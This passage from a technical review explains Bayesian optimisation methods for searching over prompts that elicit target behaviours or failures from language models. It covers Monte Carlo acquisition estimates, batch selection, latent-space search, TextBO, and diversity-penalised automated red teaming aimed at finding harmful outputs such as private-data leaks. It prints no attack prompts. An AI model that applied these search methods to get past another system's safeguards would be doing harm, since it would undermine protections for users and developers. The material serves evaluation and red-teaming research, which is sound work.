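Suppose 500 candidates have the same posterior mean and a spread of 0.2, with β = 1 and K = 100. Each estimated upper confidence bound has a standard error of 0.2 × 0.123 = 0.025. If the errors are independent, the largest of 500 normal errors averages about 3.04 standard errors. The winner therefore appears about 0.07 better than the others, although all are equal.

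If the candidates really are equal, it doesn't matter which one the search chooses. But if one prompt has a posterior mean 0.05 higher than the rest, it would have the highest estimate only about 17% of the time. In the other rounds, the search would query a worse prompt whose estimate was higher by chance. With 1,000 draws, the false advantage falls to about 0.02 and the better prompt almost always has the highest estimate. Reducing the false advantage to 0.01 would take about 5,500 draws.

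These figures assume independent errors, which would require a separate set of draws for each candidate. The procedure above uses the same K parameter draws for all of them. If the draws happen to include too many optimistic networks, the estimates for similar prompts all rise together, and their ranking changes less. For two prompts with the same spread σ and correlation ρ between their predictions, the standard error of the difference between their estimated means is

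σ · √(2(1 − ρ)/K).

With σ = 0.2 and K = 100, this is 0.028 for independent predictions and 0.013 for predictions with a correlation of 0.8. If all 500 candidates had pairwise correlations of 0.8, the false advantage in the example would fall from 0.07 to about 0.04. Sharing the draws does not reduce the error of a comparison between prompts whose predictions are uncorrelated, and it increases the error if the predictions are negatively correlated.

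An evaluator can also use more draws for some candidates than for others. The search could use 100 draws per candidate to pick the 20 most promising, then estimate those 20 again with 5,000 fresh draws each. That takes 150,000 predictions instead of the 2.5 million needed to use 5,000 draws for all 500 candidates. The second estimates need fresh draws because errors in the first estimates affected which 20 were picked.

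Sampling error is partly useful, however, because it adds exploration. It is proportional to the posterior standard deviation, so the prompts whose scores it inflates enough to be selected tend to be ones the surrogate is uncertain about. With one draw and no spread term, the procedure becomes Thompson sampling. But if there are too few draws, the search explores more than the chosen β implies, by an amount the evaluator did not set.

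*TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses this kind of selection deliberately. The method has no surrogate model whose moments can be calculated. Instead, a language model writes N possible edits to the current prompt, and a critic, also a language model, predicts which edited prompt will give the best result. The search moves to that prompt and repeats these steps several times before running an evaluation.

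The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best edit resembles adding a multiple of the spread to the mean. Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that, under certain conditions, their rule moves the prompt in a direction that increases an upper confidence bound with β proportional to √(ln N). Raising N from 4 to 64 multiplies this β by only 1.7.

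In eight simulated advertising tasks, *TextBO* improved faster per evaluation than two other methods that rely on language models. But an evaluator looking for misbehaviour has some reason for caution, because the method's spread comes from the variety of the proposed edits, which may not be greatest where the scores leave the most uncertainty.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Zhang and colleagues consider two ways of obtaining the parameter draws. One is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a set of weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior probability is highest. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a while and proposes the end point as the next draw. It accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that corrects for simulation errors. If the process runs long enough, the draws follow the exact posterior.

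Consecutive draws are not independent, because each path starts where the last one ended. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.6 that decays geometrically with the distance between draws, 100 draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 25 independent ones, and the standard error is twice that of 100 independent draws. The early draws also depend on the arbitrary starting point, so practitioners usually discard them.

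Published searches often use few draws. In a comparison of surrogates, *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) sampled networks with four layers of 128 units, discarding 50 iterations and keeping 50. Even if those 50 draws were independent, the standard error of an estimated posterior mean would be 14% of the posterior standard deviation.

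Li and colleagues tested several ways of approximating the posterior on artificial and practical optimisation problems, with ten runs of each. Among networks that treat all their weights as uncertain, those using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best. Deep ensembles, which train the same network several times from different random starting weights and treat the trained networks as draws from the posterior, did poorly. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since ensembles improved greatly when the search could make more queries. In the 2025 comparison, however, ensembles performed about as well as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on four artificial functions.

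Even with accurate sampling, the spread can be unreasonable, because the posterior depends on how the evaluator sets up the network. In an example with four observed points, Li and colleagues found that a small prior variance for the weights made the uncertainty collapse, while adding layers or widening them increased it. No architecture was best on every problem. By combining the mean from one surrogate with the uncertainty from another, they found that networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often had better means than Gaussian processes, but Gaussian processes had better uncertainty estimates.

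Two of the neural surrogates in their study need no parameter draws because they keep the exact Gaussian process formulas for the mean and variance. Deep kernel learning passes each input through an ordinary trained network and fits a Gaussian process to the output. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. The infinitely wide network did especially well on problems with many input dimensions, so an evaluator who wants a neural surrogate may be able to avoid Monte Carlo error.

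### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions and draws from that instead. A common choice of family gives each weight an independent normal distribution. The draws are independent and take little compute, but their average converges to the mean of the approximation, not of the posterior. Taking more draws reduces the sampling error but not the approximation error.

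This can erase the information that exploration depends on. The error is easy to see in a surrogate with two weights that predicts W₁z₁ + W₂z₂, because exact formulas exist for this case. Suppose the search has tested many prompts with representation (1, −1) and none with (1, 1). The scores have fixed the difference between the weights but not their sum. In the posterior, each weight might have a standard deviation of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them.

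| Prompt | True posterior standard deviation | With independent normal weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), often tested | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| (1, 1), never tested | 0.195 | 0.062 |

The true posterior has more than four times as much spread for the untested prompt as for the tested one. The best approximation with independent weights gives both prompts the same spread. Changing β cannot correct this, because β multiplies both spreads by the same factor.

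Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, studied what such errors do to a search in the long run. They considered a finite list of options, each of which returns 0 or 1 with its own unknown probability, and measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions with densities p₁ and p₂, it is

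KL(p₁, p₂) = ∫ p₁(x) log(p₁(x)/p₂(x)) dx.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If Q is the approximation and P the true posterior, variational inference usually minimises KL(Q, P). This is large if Q gives weight to values that are implausible under P, but small if Q only leaves out some plausible values. If an approximation cut off the top 5% of the posterior and kept the rest, KL(Q, P) would be only 0.05, while KL(P, Q) would be infinite.

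An upper confidence bound uses the top of the distribution. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the divergence in one order is arbitrarily small but the regret still grows in proportion to the number of queries, T, so the average regret per query does not go to zero. If the divergences in both orders stay below a constant, a modified rule keeps the regret to O(√T · (log T)^c), and the average regret does go to zero.

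Their rule queries the option with the highest posterior quantile. With an exact posterior, the standard choice is roughly the 1 − 1/t quantile at query t. They use 1 − 1/√t instead, because an approximate posterior is least reliable in its extreme tail. The guarantee is not useful in practice for a small budget, because the proof requires c to be at least 5, and √T · (log T)⁵ is about 59,000 when T is 200. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to scores that are linear in an option's features. Again, the usual rate of regret holds only if the approximation meets more than one such condition.

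Huang and colleagues also describe an earlier result showing that, in Thompson sampling, a small, constant error in the approximate posterior can stop the average regret from shrinking, and that adding a little forced exploration fixes this. The count bonus probably helps in a similar way.

### What the convergence result covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, within one round of the search, the highest Monte Carlo estimate of the acquisition function converges with probability one to the function's highest true value as the number of draws, K, grows. The proof holds the round's scores and finite candidate set fixed. It assumes independent draws from the exact posterior and predictions with finite variance.

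The proof has three steps.

1. By the law of large numbers, the average prediction for each candidate converges to its posterior mean, and the average squared prediction converges to its posterior counterpart. The estimated spread therefore converges too.
2. There are finitely many candidates, so the largest error among them, d, also goes to zero.
3. If no estimate is wrong by more than d, the highest estimate can't differ from the highest true value by more than d.

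It also follows that the chosen candidate's true value is within 2d of the best candidate's, because its estimate is at least as high as the best candidate's estimate and each estimate is off by at most d.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws are not independent, so Zhang and colleagues assume directly that the averages converge. With variational inference, the procedure converges to the prompt with the highest value under the approximation, which may not be the prompt that the exact rule prefers. The experiments with 100 draws mentioned above used variational inference for a Bayesian neural network, so more draws would not necessarily have led those searches to the exact rule's preferred candidates.

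The result gives no convergence rate, so an evaluator can't use it to judge whether 100 draws are enough. It also covers only a single round of the search. The theorem that the search eventually finds the best prompt assumes exact posterior moments in every round, so it doesn't apply to a search that estimates them from 100 draws each time.

The gap may not matter much in the long run. The count bonus has no sampling error, and the estimated spread of a prompt shrinks as the search queries it, so a search with a fixed number of draws would probably still return to every prompt eventually. Nobody appears to have proved this for the prompt-selection method. On a budget of a few hundred queries, the size of the error in each round matters more. An evaluator can measure it by repeating step 1 several times with new draws before a query and checking whether the same prompt is selected each time.

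### Choosing several prompts at once

An evaluator can often send several prompts to the target model in parallel, but must then choose the whole batch of q prompts before seeing any of their scores. Choosing the q prompts with the highest upper confidence bounds works badly, because close paraphrases have similar bounds and the batch may consist of near-copies.

Suppose β is 1 and three prompts all have a posterior standard deviation of 0.10. A and its paraphrase A′ each have a mean of 0.50, and their correlation is 0.9. C has a mean of 0.48 and is uncorrelated with both. The individual bounds are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, so the top two are A and A′, even though scoring A would remove most of the uncertainty about A′.

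Earlier batch methods imitate a search that queries one prompt at a time. With a Gaussian process, for example, the search can choose A, shrink the uncertainties as if it already had A's score, and then choose again. It can do this before A is scored because the posterior variance does not depend on the score. With a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation of A′ falls to 0.077 and its bound to 0.577, so the search adds C to the batch.

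Wilson, Moriconi and colleagues (2017), in *The reparameterization trick for acquisition functions*, define an upper confidence bound for the batch as a whole. They first write the ordinary bound as an average. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so μ + β·σ equals the average of μ + |y| if y is normal with mean zero and variance (β²π/2)·σ². For a batch, they take the highest of these values in each random draw and average the result:

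batch UCB = E[ max over i of (μᵢ + |yᵢ|) ],

where y now has covariance (β²π/2)·Σ, and Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the q prompts. (They write √β for the multiplier called β here.) If two prompts always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing to the maximum. If they vary independently, either may provide it.

In the example, the pair A and A′ has a value of 0.620, while the pair A and C has a value of 0.632. The batch rule therefore selects A and C, because a second independent chance of a high score outweighs C's slightly lower mean.

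The average has no convenient formula for larger batches, so Wilson and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo. They draw vectors ε₁ to ε_K of q independent standard normal numbers and compute

(1/K) · Σ over k of max over i of (μᵢ + |β·√(π/2)·(L·ε_k)ᵢ|),

where L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. Multiplying by L gives the independent numbers the correlations of the prompts. This rewriting, called reparameterisation, separates the randomness from the prompts. The vectors ε_k do not depend on which batch the search is considering, while μ and L do. The same form is still in use in *Bayesian Optimization with Fisher Information Geometry* (2026).

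A neural surrogate can supply joint draws, though not a normal posterior. An evaluator could replace μᵢ with the estimated mean and L·ε_k with the deviations f(zᵢ; W_k) − μ̂(zᵢ). Each parameter draw W_k has to be the same for every prompt in the batch, because otherwise the correlations are lost and the method treats two paraphrases as independent. For a single prompt, the resulting spread differs slightly from the sample standard deviation when the predictions are not normal. For prompt P in the five-draw example, it would be 0.201 instead of 0.224.

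There are about 255 billion ways to choose five prompts from 500, so the search can't evaluate every batch. *Maximizing acquisition functions for Bayesian optimization* (2018) discusses a greedy alternative for acquisition functions of this kind. The search starts with the best single prompt and repeatedly adds the one that raises the batch's value most. For a batch of five, this takes fewer than 2,500 evaluations.

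### Keeping the base samples fixed

The vectors ε_k are called base samples. If the search drew new ones each time it evaluated a batch, the same batch would get a different value each time, and the search would tend to choose a batch whose value was high by chance. *BoTorch* (Balandat, Karrer and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software library for Bayesian optimisation, draws the base samples once and keeps them fixed while it searches for the best batch. All the batches are then evaluated with the same random numbers, just as all the candidates share the same parameter draws in the procedure for single prompts.

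With fixed base samples, the estimate always returns the same value for the same input, so an optimiser designed for noise-free functions can maximise it. The answer is slightly biased towards batches that suit those particular samples, but Balandat and colleagues found that this had only a minor effect compared with using exact values, and the results were often better than when they redrew the samples at each step.

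They also prove a stronger convergence result than the one for prompt selection. For a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel on a bounded continuous space, the batch that maximises the estimate converges to a true maximiser as the number of base samples grows. Under further conditions, the probability that the batch lies more than a given distance from a true maximiser falls exponentially with that number. This result also concerns a single round.

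Balandat and colleagues reduce the error further with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces independent random points with points that cover the space more evenly. Independent draws leave gaps and clusters by chance, which gives some outcomes too much weight in the estimate. Even coverage is easiest to achieve in few dimensions, so the method suits a batch of five prompts, where each base sample has five entries, better than the posterior of a neural network with thousands of weights.

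The base samples should stay fixed within a round and be redrawn for the next one. Zhang and colleagues draw a new set of parameters after each score and reuse it until they have chosen the next prompt. If an unlucky set of draws undervalues a prompt, that prompt gets a new estimate in the next round.

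## Maximising the acquisition function when candidates are too many to check

Choosing the next prompt uses none of the query budget, but checking every candidate takes computation. The Monte Carlo procedure in the previous section makes one prediction per candidate for each parameter draw, so a million candidates with 100 draws would need 100 million predictions per round.

Even that is often practical. A network with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units takes about 7,400 multiplications per prediction, so a round with a million candidates takes about 740 billion. A graphics processor can do this in roughly a second and a laptop in perhaps a minute. Checking every candidate becomes impractical with a much larger surrogate, or when prompts have too many optional parts to list every combination.

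One option is to evaluate the acquisition function on a random subset of the candidates. The best of 10,000 candidates drawn from a million has a 95% chance of ranking in the top 300. But after a first success, the highest acquisition values may belong to a few close variants of the successful prompt. If there are 100 of these, the subset has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### Putting a probability on each candidate

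Probabilistic reparameterisation turns the search through a list into an optimisation over probabilities. Daulton, Balandat and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization*, introduced it for engineering and scientific design problems, and Zhang and colleagues adapt it to prompts. They give candidate i a weight θᵢ between 0 and 1, and a probability equal to its share of the total weight S:

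pᵢ = θᵢ/S.

If aᵢ is the acquisition value of candidate i, a random draw has the expected value

A(θ) = Σ pᵢaᵢ = (Σ θᵢaᵢ)/S.

The weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so gradient ascent can increase A. By the quotient rule,

∂A/∂θⱼ = (S·aⱼ − Σ θᵢaᵢ)/S² = (aⱼ − A)/S.

A candidate's weight therefore rises if its acquisition value is above the current average and falls if it is below. Here is one step of size 1 with three candidates, starting from an average of 0.70.

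| Candidate | Acquisition value | Weight | Gradient | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.133 | 0.633 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.133 | 0.367 | 0.24 |

The average rises to 0.736, and further steps move more probability to B.

The exact gradient requires every acquisition value, which is what the method is supposed to avoid. It therefore draws I candidates from the current probabilities and averages

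a(z) · ∇ log p(z)

over them. This is correct on average because p·∇ log p = ∇p, so its expected value is Σ aᵢ∇pᵢ, the gradient of A. If the method draws candidate i, the entry of ∇ log p for that candidate is 1/θᵢ − 1/S, and every other entry is −1/S.

A gradient estimated from a single draw can be badly misleading. If C is drawn in the example, the estimate is −0.333 for A, −0.333 for B and +0.667 for C, so the worst candidate gains weight. Daulton and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, such as a moving average of recent acquisition values. With a baseline of 0.70, the same draw gives +0.133, +0.133 and −0.267. The expected gradient stays the same, but the standard deviation of B's entry falls from 0.76 to 0.11. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for prompts has no baseline, so adding one would be an easy improvement.

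### Why the best candidate stays the same

Let M be the highest acquisition value. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

M − A(θ) = Σ pᵢ(M − aᵢ).

No term on the right is negative, so A can't exceed M. It equals M only when every candidate with positive probability has the value M. The optimal weights therefore put all the probability on the best candidate, or divide it in any way among candidates tied for best, so every draw is a best candidate. Zhang and colleagues prove this theorem for prompts. Daulton and colleagues prove a more general version and conclude that a search that fully maximises A keeps the regret guarantee of the original acquisition function.

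A finite number of steps may end far from that optimum. In the prompt algorithm, the weights start at random values averaging 0.5 and always stay between 0 and 1. With 1,000 candidates, raising the best one's weight almost to 1 and leaving the others at 0.5 would give it a probability of only 0.2%. To give it 90%, the other 999 weights would have to add up to about 0.11. The algorithm then draws the next prompt at random, so stopping early can produce a mediocre choice. It would be safer to query the candidate with the highest acquisition value among all those drawn during the ascent.

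### Comparison with checking every candidate

In the experiments with 100 parameter draws, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with direct maximisation on sets of 200, 500, 800 and 1,000 candidates, with a budget of 500 queries. The tasks were picking the largest animal from a list with GPT-3.5-turbo and sorting words with text-davinci-003. They ran each search 15 times.

Direct maximisation found better prompts than the reparameterised search in every setting, though the reparameterised search improved with more starting points and gradient steps. Direct maximisation took almost proportionally longer as the number of candidates grew, while the reparameterised search's computing time barely changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend direct maximisation for small candidate sets and reparameterisation for large ones.

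The experiment's count bonus, 2/√(n + 1), was large enough to favour nearly every new prompt over a repeat. With 800 or 1,000 candidates, direct maximisation would have queried almost no prompt twice, so we can learn little from the comparison about searches that return to promising prompts.

Reparameterisation also does not always reduce computation. Each round computes the acquisition function once for every draw, at every step, from every starting point. Daulton and colleagues report good results with 20 starting points and 200 steps, and they use 128 draws per step in their experiments. These settings require 512,000 evaluations per round, whereas checking a list of 1,000 candidates directly requires only 1,000. Storing computed values would avoid repeats, but reparameterisation would still save little computation over direct maximisation unless the list were very long.

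### Beyond a finite list

The prompt version stores one weight per candidate, so a billion prompts would need a billion weights. It can speed up searching a long list, but it cannot generate a prompt that isn't on the list.

The original method scales further because it gives each part of a design its own distribution. Suppose a prompt template has ten slots, such as the speaker's role and the setting, with eight options for each. This gives about 1.07 billion possible prompts but only 80 probabilities to optimise. Every draw is a complete prompt, so the surrogate can still use its text embedding. Daulton and colleagues tested their method on eight problems, one of which had 50 yes-or-no choices. Either the basic method or a version restricted to a local region beat every alternative on seven problems, and one alternative matched it on the eighth.

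However, separate distributions can trap the ascent at a local maximum. Suppose a prompt has an acquisition value of 1.0 with both of two optional features, 0.8 with neither and 0 with only one. If both features have probabilities near zero, raising either probability lowers the expected value, so the ascent stops at 0.8. Running the ascent from several starting points helps to avoid this. The version with one weight per candidate doesn't have this problem, because A is linear in the probabilities.

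A language model can replace the stored weights, since it assigns a probability to any text. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model so that its probability of writing a candidate approaches the posterior probability that this candidate is the best. Sampling from the model then approximates Thompson sampling, without listing candidates or maximising an acquisition function. The paper applies the method to improving answers to frequently asked questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. For elicitation, the evaluator would train a separate prompt-writing model and leave the target model unchanged.

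### Searching a latent space

Another way to find prompts outside the candidate list is to search the vector space of a text autoencoder. The search runs gradient ascent on the acquisition function from several starting vectors, then decodes the best vector it reaches into a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues use a search of this kind as an optional refinement after choosing prompts from a finite list. A neural network learns a new projection of the 3,584-entry vectors by maximising the marginal likelihood of the scores collected so far. The resulting Gaussian process makes predictions throughout the latent space, so the search can test prompts outside the original list. Zhang and colleagues split 1,000 calls between the two stages on a task where a model solves optimisation problems described in words.

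| Calls used for latent search | Accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet | Accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 31.4% |
| Last 100 | 38.1% | 32.5% |
| Last 200 | 41.7% | 35.1% |
| Last 400 | 40.6% | 34.6% |
| All | 35.8% | 30.5% |

Each figure is the average of three runs. Reserving the last 200 calls raised accuracy by about two standard errors with each model, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Using only the list and using only latent search differed by less than one standard error. In separate tests on two short tasks, searching a list of 200 prompts beat latent search at every budget from 50 to 1,000 queries, although latent search gained more from a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute latent search's poor early results to too little data, since its surrogate has to learn about the whole latent space.

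### The gap between the vector and the text

The optimiser chooses a vector, but the target model receives the decoded text. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) splits the resulting shortfall into two parts. One is the difference between the best point found and the best point in the latent space. The other is the difference between the best item the decoder can produce and the best item overall. If the best prompt the decoder can produce has an elicitation probability of 0.6 and the best prompt overall has 0.8, more queries in that latent space cannot close the gap of 0.2.

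Imperfect reconstruction can also corrupt the surrogate's data. If the evaluator encodes an existing prompt and records its score next to the vector, but the decoder turns that vector into different text, the surrogate associates the vector with the wrong prompt's score. Chu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion-based Latent Bayesian Optimization*, call this the misalignment problem and search for a vector that reproduces the original item exactly. *Latent Bayesian Optimization via Autoregressive Normalizing Flows* (2025) instead uses a one-to-one mapping from items to vectors. *HiBBO* (2025) points out that even accurate reconstruction may not preserve the relationships between items, so it doesn't guarantee a useful space.

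A search can avoid decoding by rounding each chosen vector to the nearest prompt in a fixed pool. *GRAPE* (2026) does this with 5,014 prompts for mathematical reasoning and notes that this may limit progress per step. For example, if the nearest other prompt is 0.4 away, any step shorter than 0.2 leads back to the starting prompt. Daulton and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the search repeatedly chooses the same invalid point and rounds it to a design it has already tested. Lin and colleagues' ReElicit needs neither a trained decoder nor a fixed pool, because a language model writes each prompt.

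### Trust regions

In a latent space with many dimensions, most points are far from every tried prompt. The surrogate is very uncertain about these points, so UCB tends to choose them. A trust region restricts the search to a box around the best point so far. *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs* (2022) halves the box's base side length after a set number of rounds without progress, doubles it after a run of improvements and recentres the box whenever the search finds a better point.

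Chu and colleagues choose the centre of the search region by considering both a point's score and how much improvement the area around it might offer, so the centre needn't be the highest-scoring point. If the search retrains the autoencoder, it must also recalculate the region's position in the new space. In one test in *Advancing Bayesian Optimization via Learning Correlated Latent Space* (2023), recalculating the position raised the score from 0.68 to 0.79 on a small budget.

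The usual rules for trust regions work poorly when each response scores 0 or 1. While every score is 0, all the prompts tested tie for best, so the box shrinks around an arbitrary one. If its sides halve after every ten failures, 50 failures reduce them to 1/32 of their original length. After the first success, no later response can beat the best score, so the box can only shrink. An evaluator could instead centre the box on the prompt with the highest posterior mean and keep its size fixed until some scores differ.

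### TextBO: climbing without vectors

Kang and Yoganarasimhan consider decoding too unreliable for gradient ascent, so TextBO, introduced in the previous section, works entirely in text. It imitates a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches for local maxima of the UCB from several starting points and evaluates only the maxima it finds. In their advertising experiments, TextBO improved five prompts in parallel over ten rounds. In each round, every prompt went through the following steps.

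1. The critic model reads a summary of what worked in earlier rounds and proposes five edits. For a picture of a plant-based burger, it might suggest showing friends eating it at a barbecue.
2. The method applies each edit separately, and an image model generates an advertisement from each edited prompt.
3. The critic compares the advertisements in a knockout tournament, and the winner's prompt becomes the current prompt.
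4. Steps 1 to 3 run five times in total.
5. The method evaluates the final advertisement and returns to the previous prompt if the score has not improved.

After each round, the critic updates its summary using the results from all five prompts.

The theoretical argument treats every prompt as a point e in an embedding space that the method never computes. Each of N edits moves the prompt a short distance ε in a random direction. The argument assumes that the critic gives the edited prompt eᵢ a private score of

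Yᵢ = μ(eᵢ) + σ(eᵢ)·ξᵢ,

where μ and σ are the critic's implicit mean and uncertainty, and ξᵢ is standard normal noise. Among many edits, the largest noise value is close to q, the level that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. The winning edit therefore approximately maximises μ + q·σ, which is a UCB with β = q, and in the limit the winning direction converges to the gradient of this UCB.

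Kang and Yoganarasimhan's proof relies on four assumptions:

- Small edits can move the embedding in every direction, by almost exactly the intended distance.
- μ and σ change smoothly.
- The noise is independent across edits, and the critic always picks the highest private score.
- The number of edits goes to infinity before the step size goes to zero.

With the five edits used in the experiments, q is only 0.84. Five random directions are also too few to find the gradient. In 20 dimensions, the chance that any of them lies within 60 degrees of it is only 5%, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. TextBO may still work well because a critic's suggestions are not random, but its success would then come mainly from the quality of those suggestions, which the theorem does not explain.

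Kang and Yoganarasimhan also argue that TextBO inherits UCB's regret guarantees, but the theorem covers only the direction of a single step. The usual guarantees require the search to find the acquisition function's highest value in every round.

### What TextBO achieved

In the advertising tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated survey respondents who rated each advertisement from 1 to 5. Starting from the five worst of 64 prompts, TextBO raised the average rating across 411 held-out simulated respondents by 0.391. GEPA, a method in which a language model reflects on earlier results and rewrites prompts, raised it by 0.317. The difference of 0.074 has a standard error of 0.025, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

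Kang and Yoganarasimhan also added TextBO's repeated selection to GEPA on three benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B and 7,500 evaluations.

| Benchmark | Initial score | GEPA | GEPA with five edits and five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 56.7 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| HoVer (checking factual claims) | 41.3 | 46.3 | 49.0 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 66.6 | 76.9 | 82.5 |

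The extra selection helped on all three, although the two-point gain on HotpotQA amounts to only six of the 300 test questions.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of exploration. In the advertising tests, GEPA was equivalent to TextBO with one edit and one step, so the two methods differed in both numbers. TextBO's advantage could come from taking more steps, or from a critic that is good at recognising better advertisements.

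TextBO's efficiency also depends on which resource is scarce. It saves evaluations, but its critic requires the output of every edited prompt, which the target model would have to produce in an elicitation search. With five prompts per round, ten rounds, five steps per prompt and five edits per step, the search would make 1,250 target-model queries for 50 scored responses. This could be worthwhile if a person has to score each response, but not if queries are limited. The critic could compare prompts without their responses, which would save queries, but its predictions would probably be worse.

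### Does the implicit rule reward uncertainty?

With an explicit surrogate, an evaluator can inspect the posterior standard deviation and change β, but TextBO provides no such standard deviation. Kang and Yoganarasimhan themselves describe simple substitutes, such as the variation among a language model's repeated answers, as often poorly calibrated. In the experiments described earlier, Lei and Cooper also found that language models' uncertainty often did not reflect how much uncertainty the data left.

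Even under the theorem's noise model, greater uncertainty only modestly raises an edit's chance of ranking first among five. If all five edits have the same mean but one has twice the spread of the others, that edit ranks first 31% of the time instead of 20%.

The tournament may entirely remove this reward for uncertainty. The theorem assumes each edit has one private score that stays fixed throughout selection, whereas TextBO compares edits in pairs and repeats each comparison with the order swapped. If the critic makes new, symmetric errors in each comparison, two edits with the same mean each win half the time, whatever their spreads. Repeated comparisons then favour the edit with the higher mean, which is pure exploitation. Uncertainty helps an edit win only if the critic's errors persist across comparisons.

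To check this, an evaluator could have the critic predict scores for a set of prompts several times, then query the target model with those prompts. If the variation in the predictions measures uncertainty, it should be larger for prompts where the average prediction is less accurate, and it should shrink for similar prompts once the critic has been updated with the new scores. Varying the number of edits while keeping the number of steps fixed would show whether the search also explores more as N grows, as the theorem implies.

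## Searching for many different failures

The searches described so far return one best prompt. That prompt can show that the target model is capable of a behaviour, but it gives developers little help in fixing the model. If they correct the response to that prompt, the model may still fail on hundreds of others for different reasons. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes failure cases, which are single bad responses, from failure modes, which are recurring patterns of cases with a common cause. A search that only maximises the behaviour score tends to find many cases of one mode.

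Variety and a high success rate are hard to combine. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods usually achieved only one of the two. Their method first uses a language model to list varied goals, then trains a prompt-writing model to achieve them.

### Diminishing returns

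Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, express the wish for variety as a utility function. Suppose each failure belongs to one of several classes, and m_c is the number found so far in class c. The total value of the search is

Σ log(m_c + 1),

where the sum runs over the classes. Each further failure in a class is worth less than the one before.

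Suppose a search has found nine false medical claims and no leaks of private data. A tenth false claim would add log(11/10) = 0.095 to the score, while a first leak would add log 2 = 0.693. A prompt with an 80% chance of producing another false claim has an expected gain of 0.076, which is less than the 0.104 expected from a prompt with a 15% chance of producing a leak. The search should therefore query the prompt that might produce a leak.

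This calculation covers only the next query. The best policy would also account for how each result affects what later queries can find, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the remaining budget. Nguyen and Garnett prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value in the worst case. In their proof, a search can locate a large group of valuable items only by first finding a small secret set, and a polynomial-time search almost never finds that set.

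Their practical method makes the simplifying assumption that all the queries left after the next one will be made in a single batch. For each possible result of the next query, it estimates the value of the best such batch. The method therefore explores more when many queries remain, without a β to set.

This approach works only if the evaluator knows the classes in advance and the surrogate model can predict them. Evaluators often don't know what kinds of failure exist, so the rest of this section describes two methods that reward variety without class labels.

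### A penalty for resembling earlier hits

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to search for many failures with a Gaussian process. Its method, Bayesian red teaming, uses a classifier to score each prompt and response together from −1 to 1, and counts any score above 0 as a hit. It aims to find as many hits as possible while keeping their wording varied.

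They measure variety by Self-BLEU, which is high when the texts in a set share many words and word pairs with one another. For each candidate prompt x, the search maximises

f(x) − λ·g(x),

where f is the unknown behaviour score, g is the Self-BLEU of the earlier hits with x added, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The evaluator can compute g without querying the target model. The penalty therefore lowers the posterior mean by λ·g(x) and leaves the posterior standard deviation unchanged.

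In this simplified example, the penalty depends on a prompt's similarity to earlier hits, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both prompts have the same posterior standard deviation, and λ is 0.3.

| Prompt | Posterior mean | Similarity to earlier hits | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | **0.11** |

The search queries B. With λ below 0.2, it would query A instead.

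The acquisition function is expected improvement on this penalised score. Lee and colleagues measure improvement against a reference value, which they compute by capping each observed score at 0, subtracting its penalty, and taking the highest result. A new prompt then only needs to be a hit and differ from the earlier ones to count as an improvement. If they used the best score so far, as is usual, one extremely offensive response would make every later hit look like no improvement.

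After each batch of ten queries, the search multiplies λ by 1.01 if the hits are more alike than a chosen limit, and divides it by 1.01 if their similarity is well below the limit. These small steps suit the 20,000 queries that Lee and colleagues allowed, since λ can double in about 700. In a search of 200 queries, where the method chooses the first 50 at random, λ could change by no more than 16%, so it would depend almost entirely on its starting value.

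Like any measure based on shared words, Self-BLEU can also give a low similarity score to two paraphrases of one question, and a high score to two questions that expose different weaknesses but follow the same template. The penalty therefore discourages repeated wording but may not lead to new failure modes.

### Varied batches and a cheaper fit

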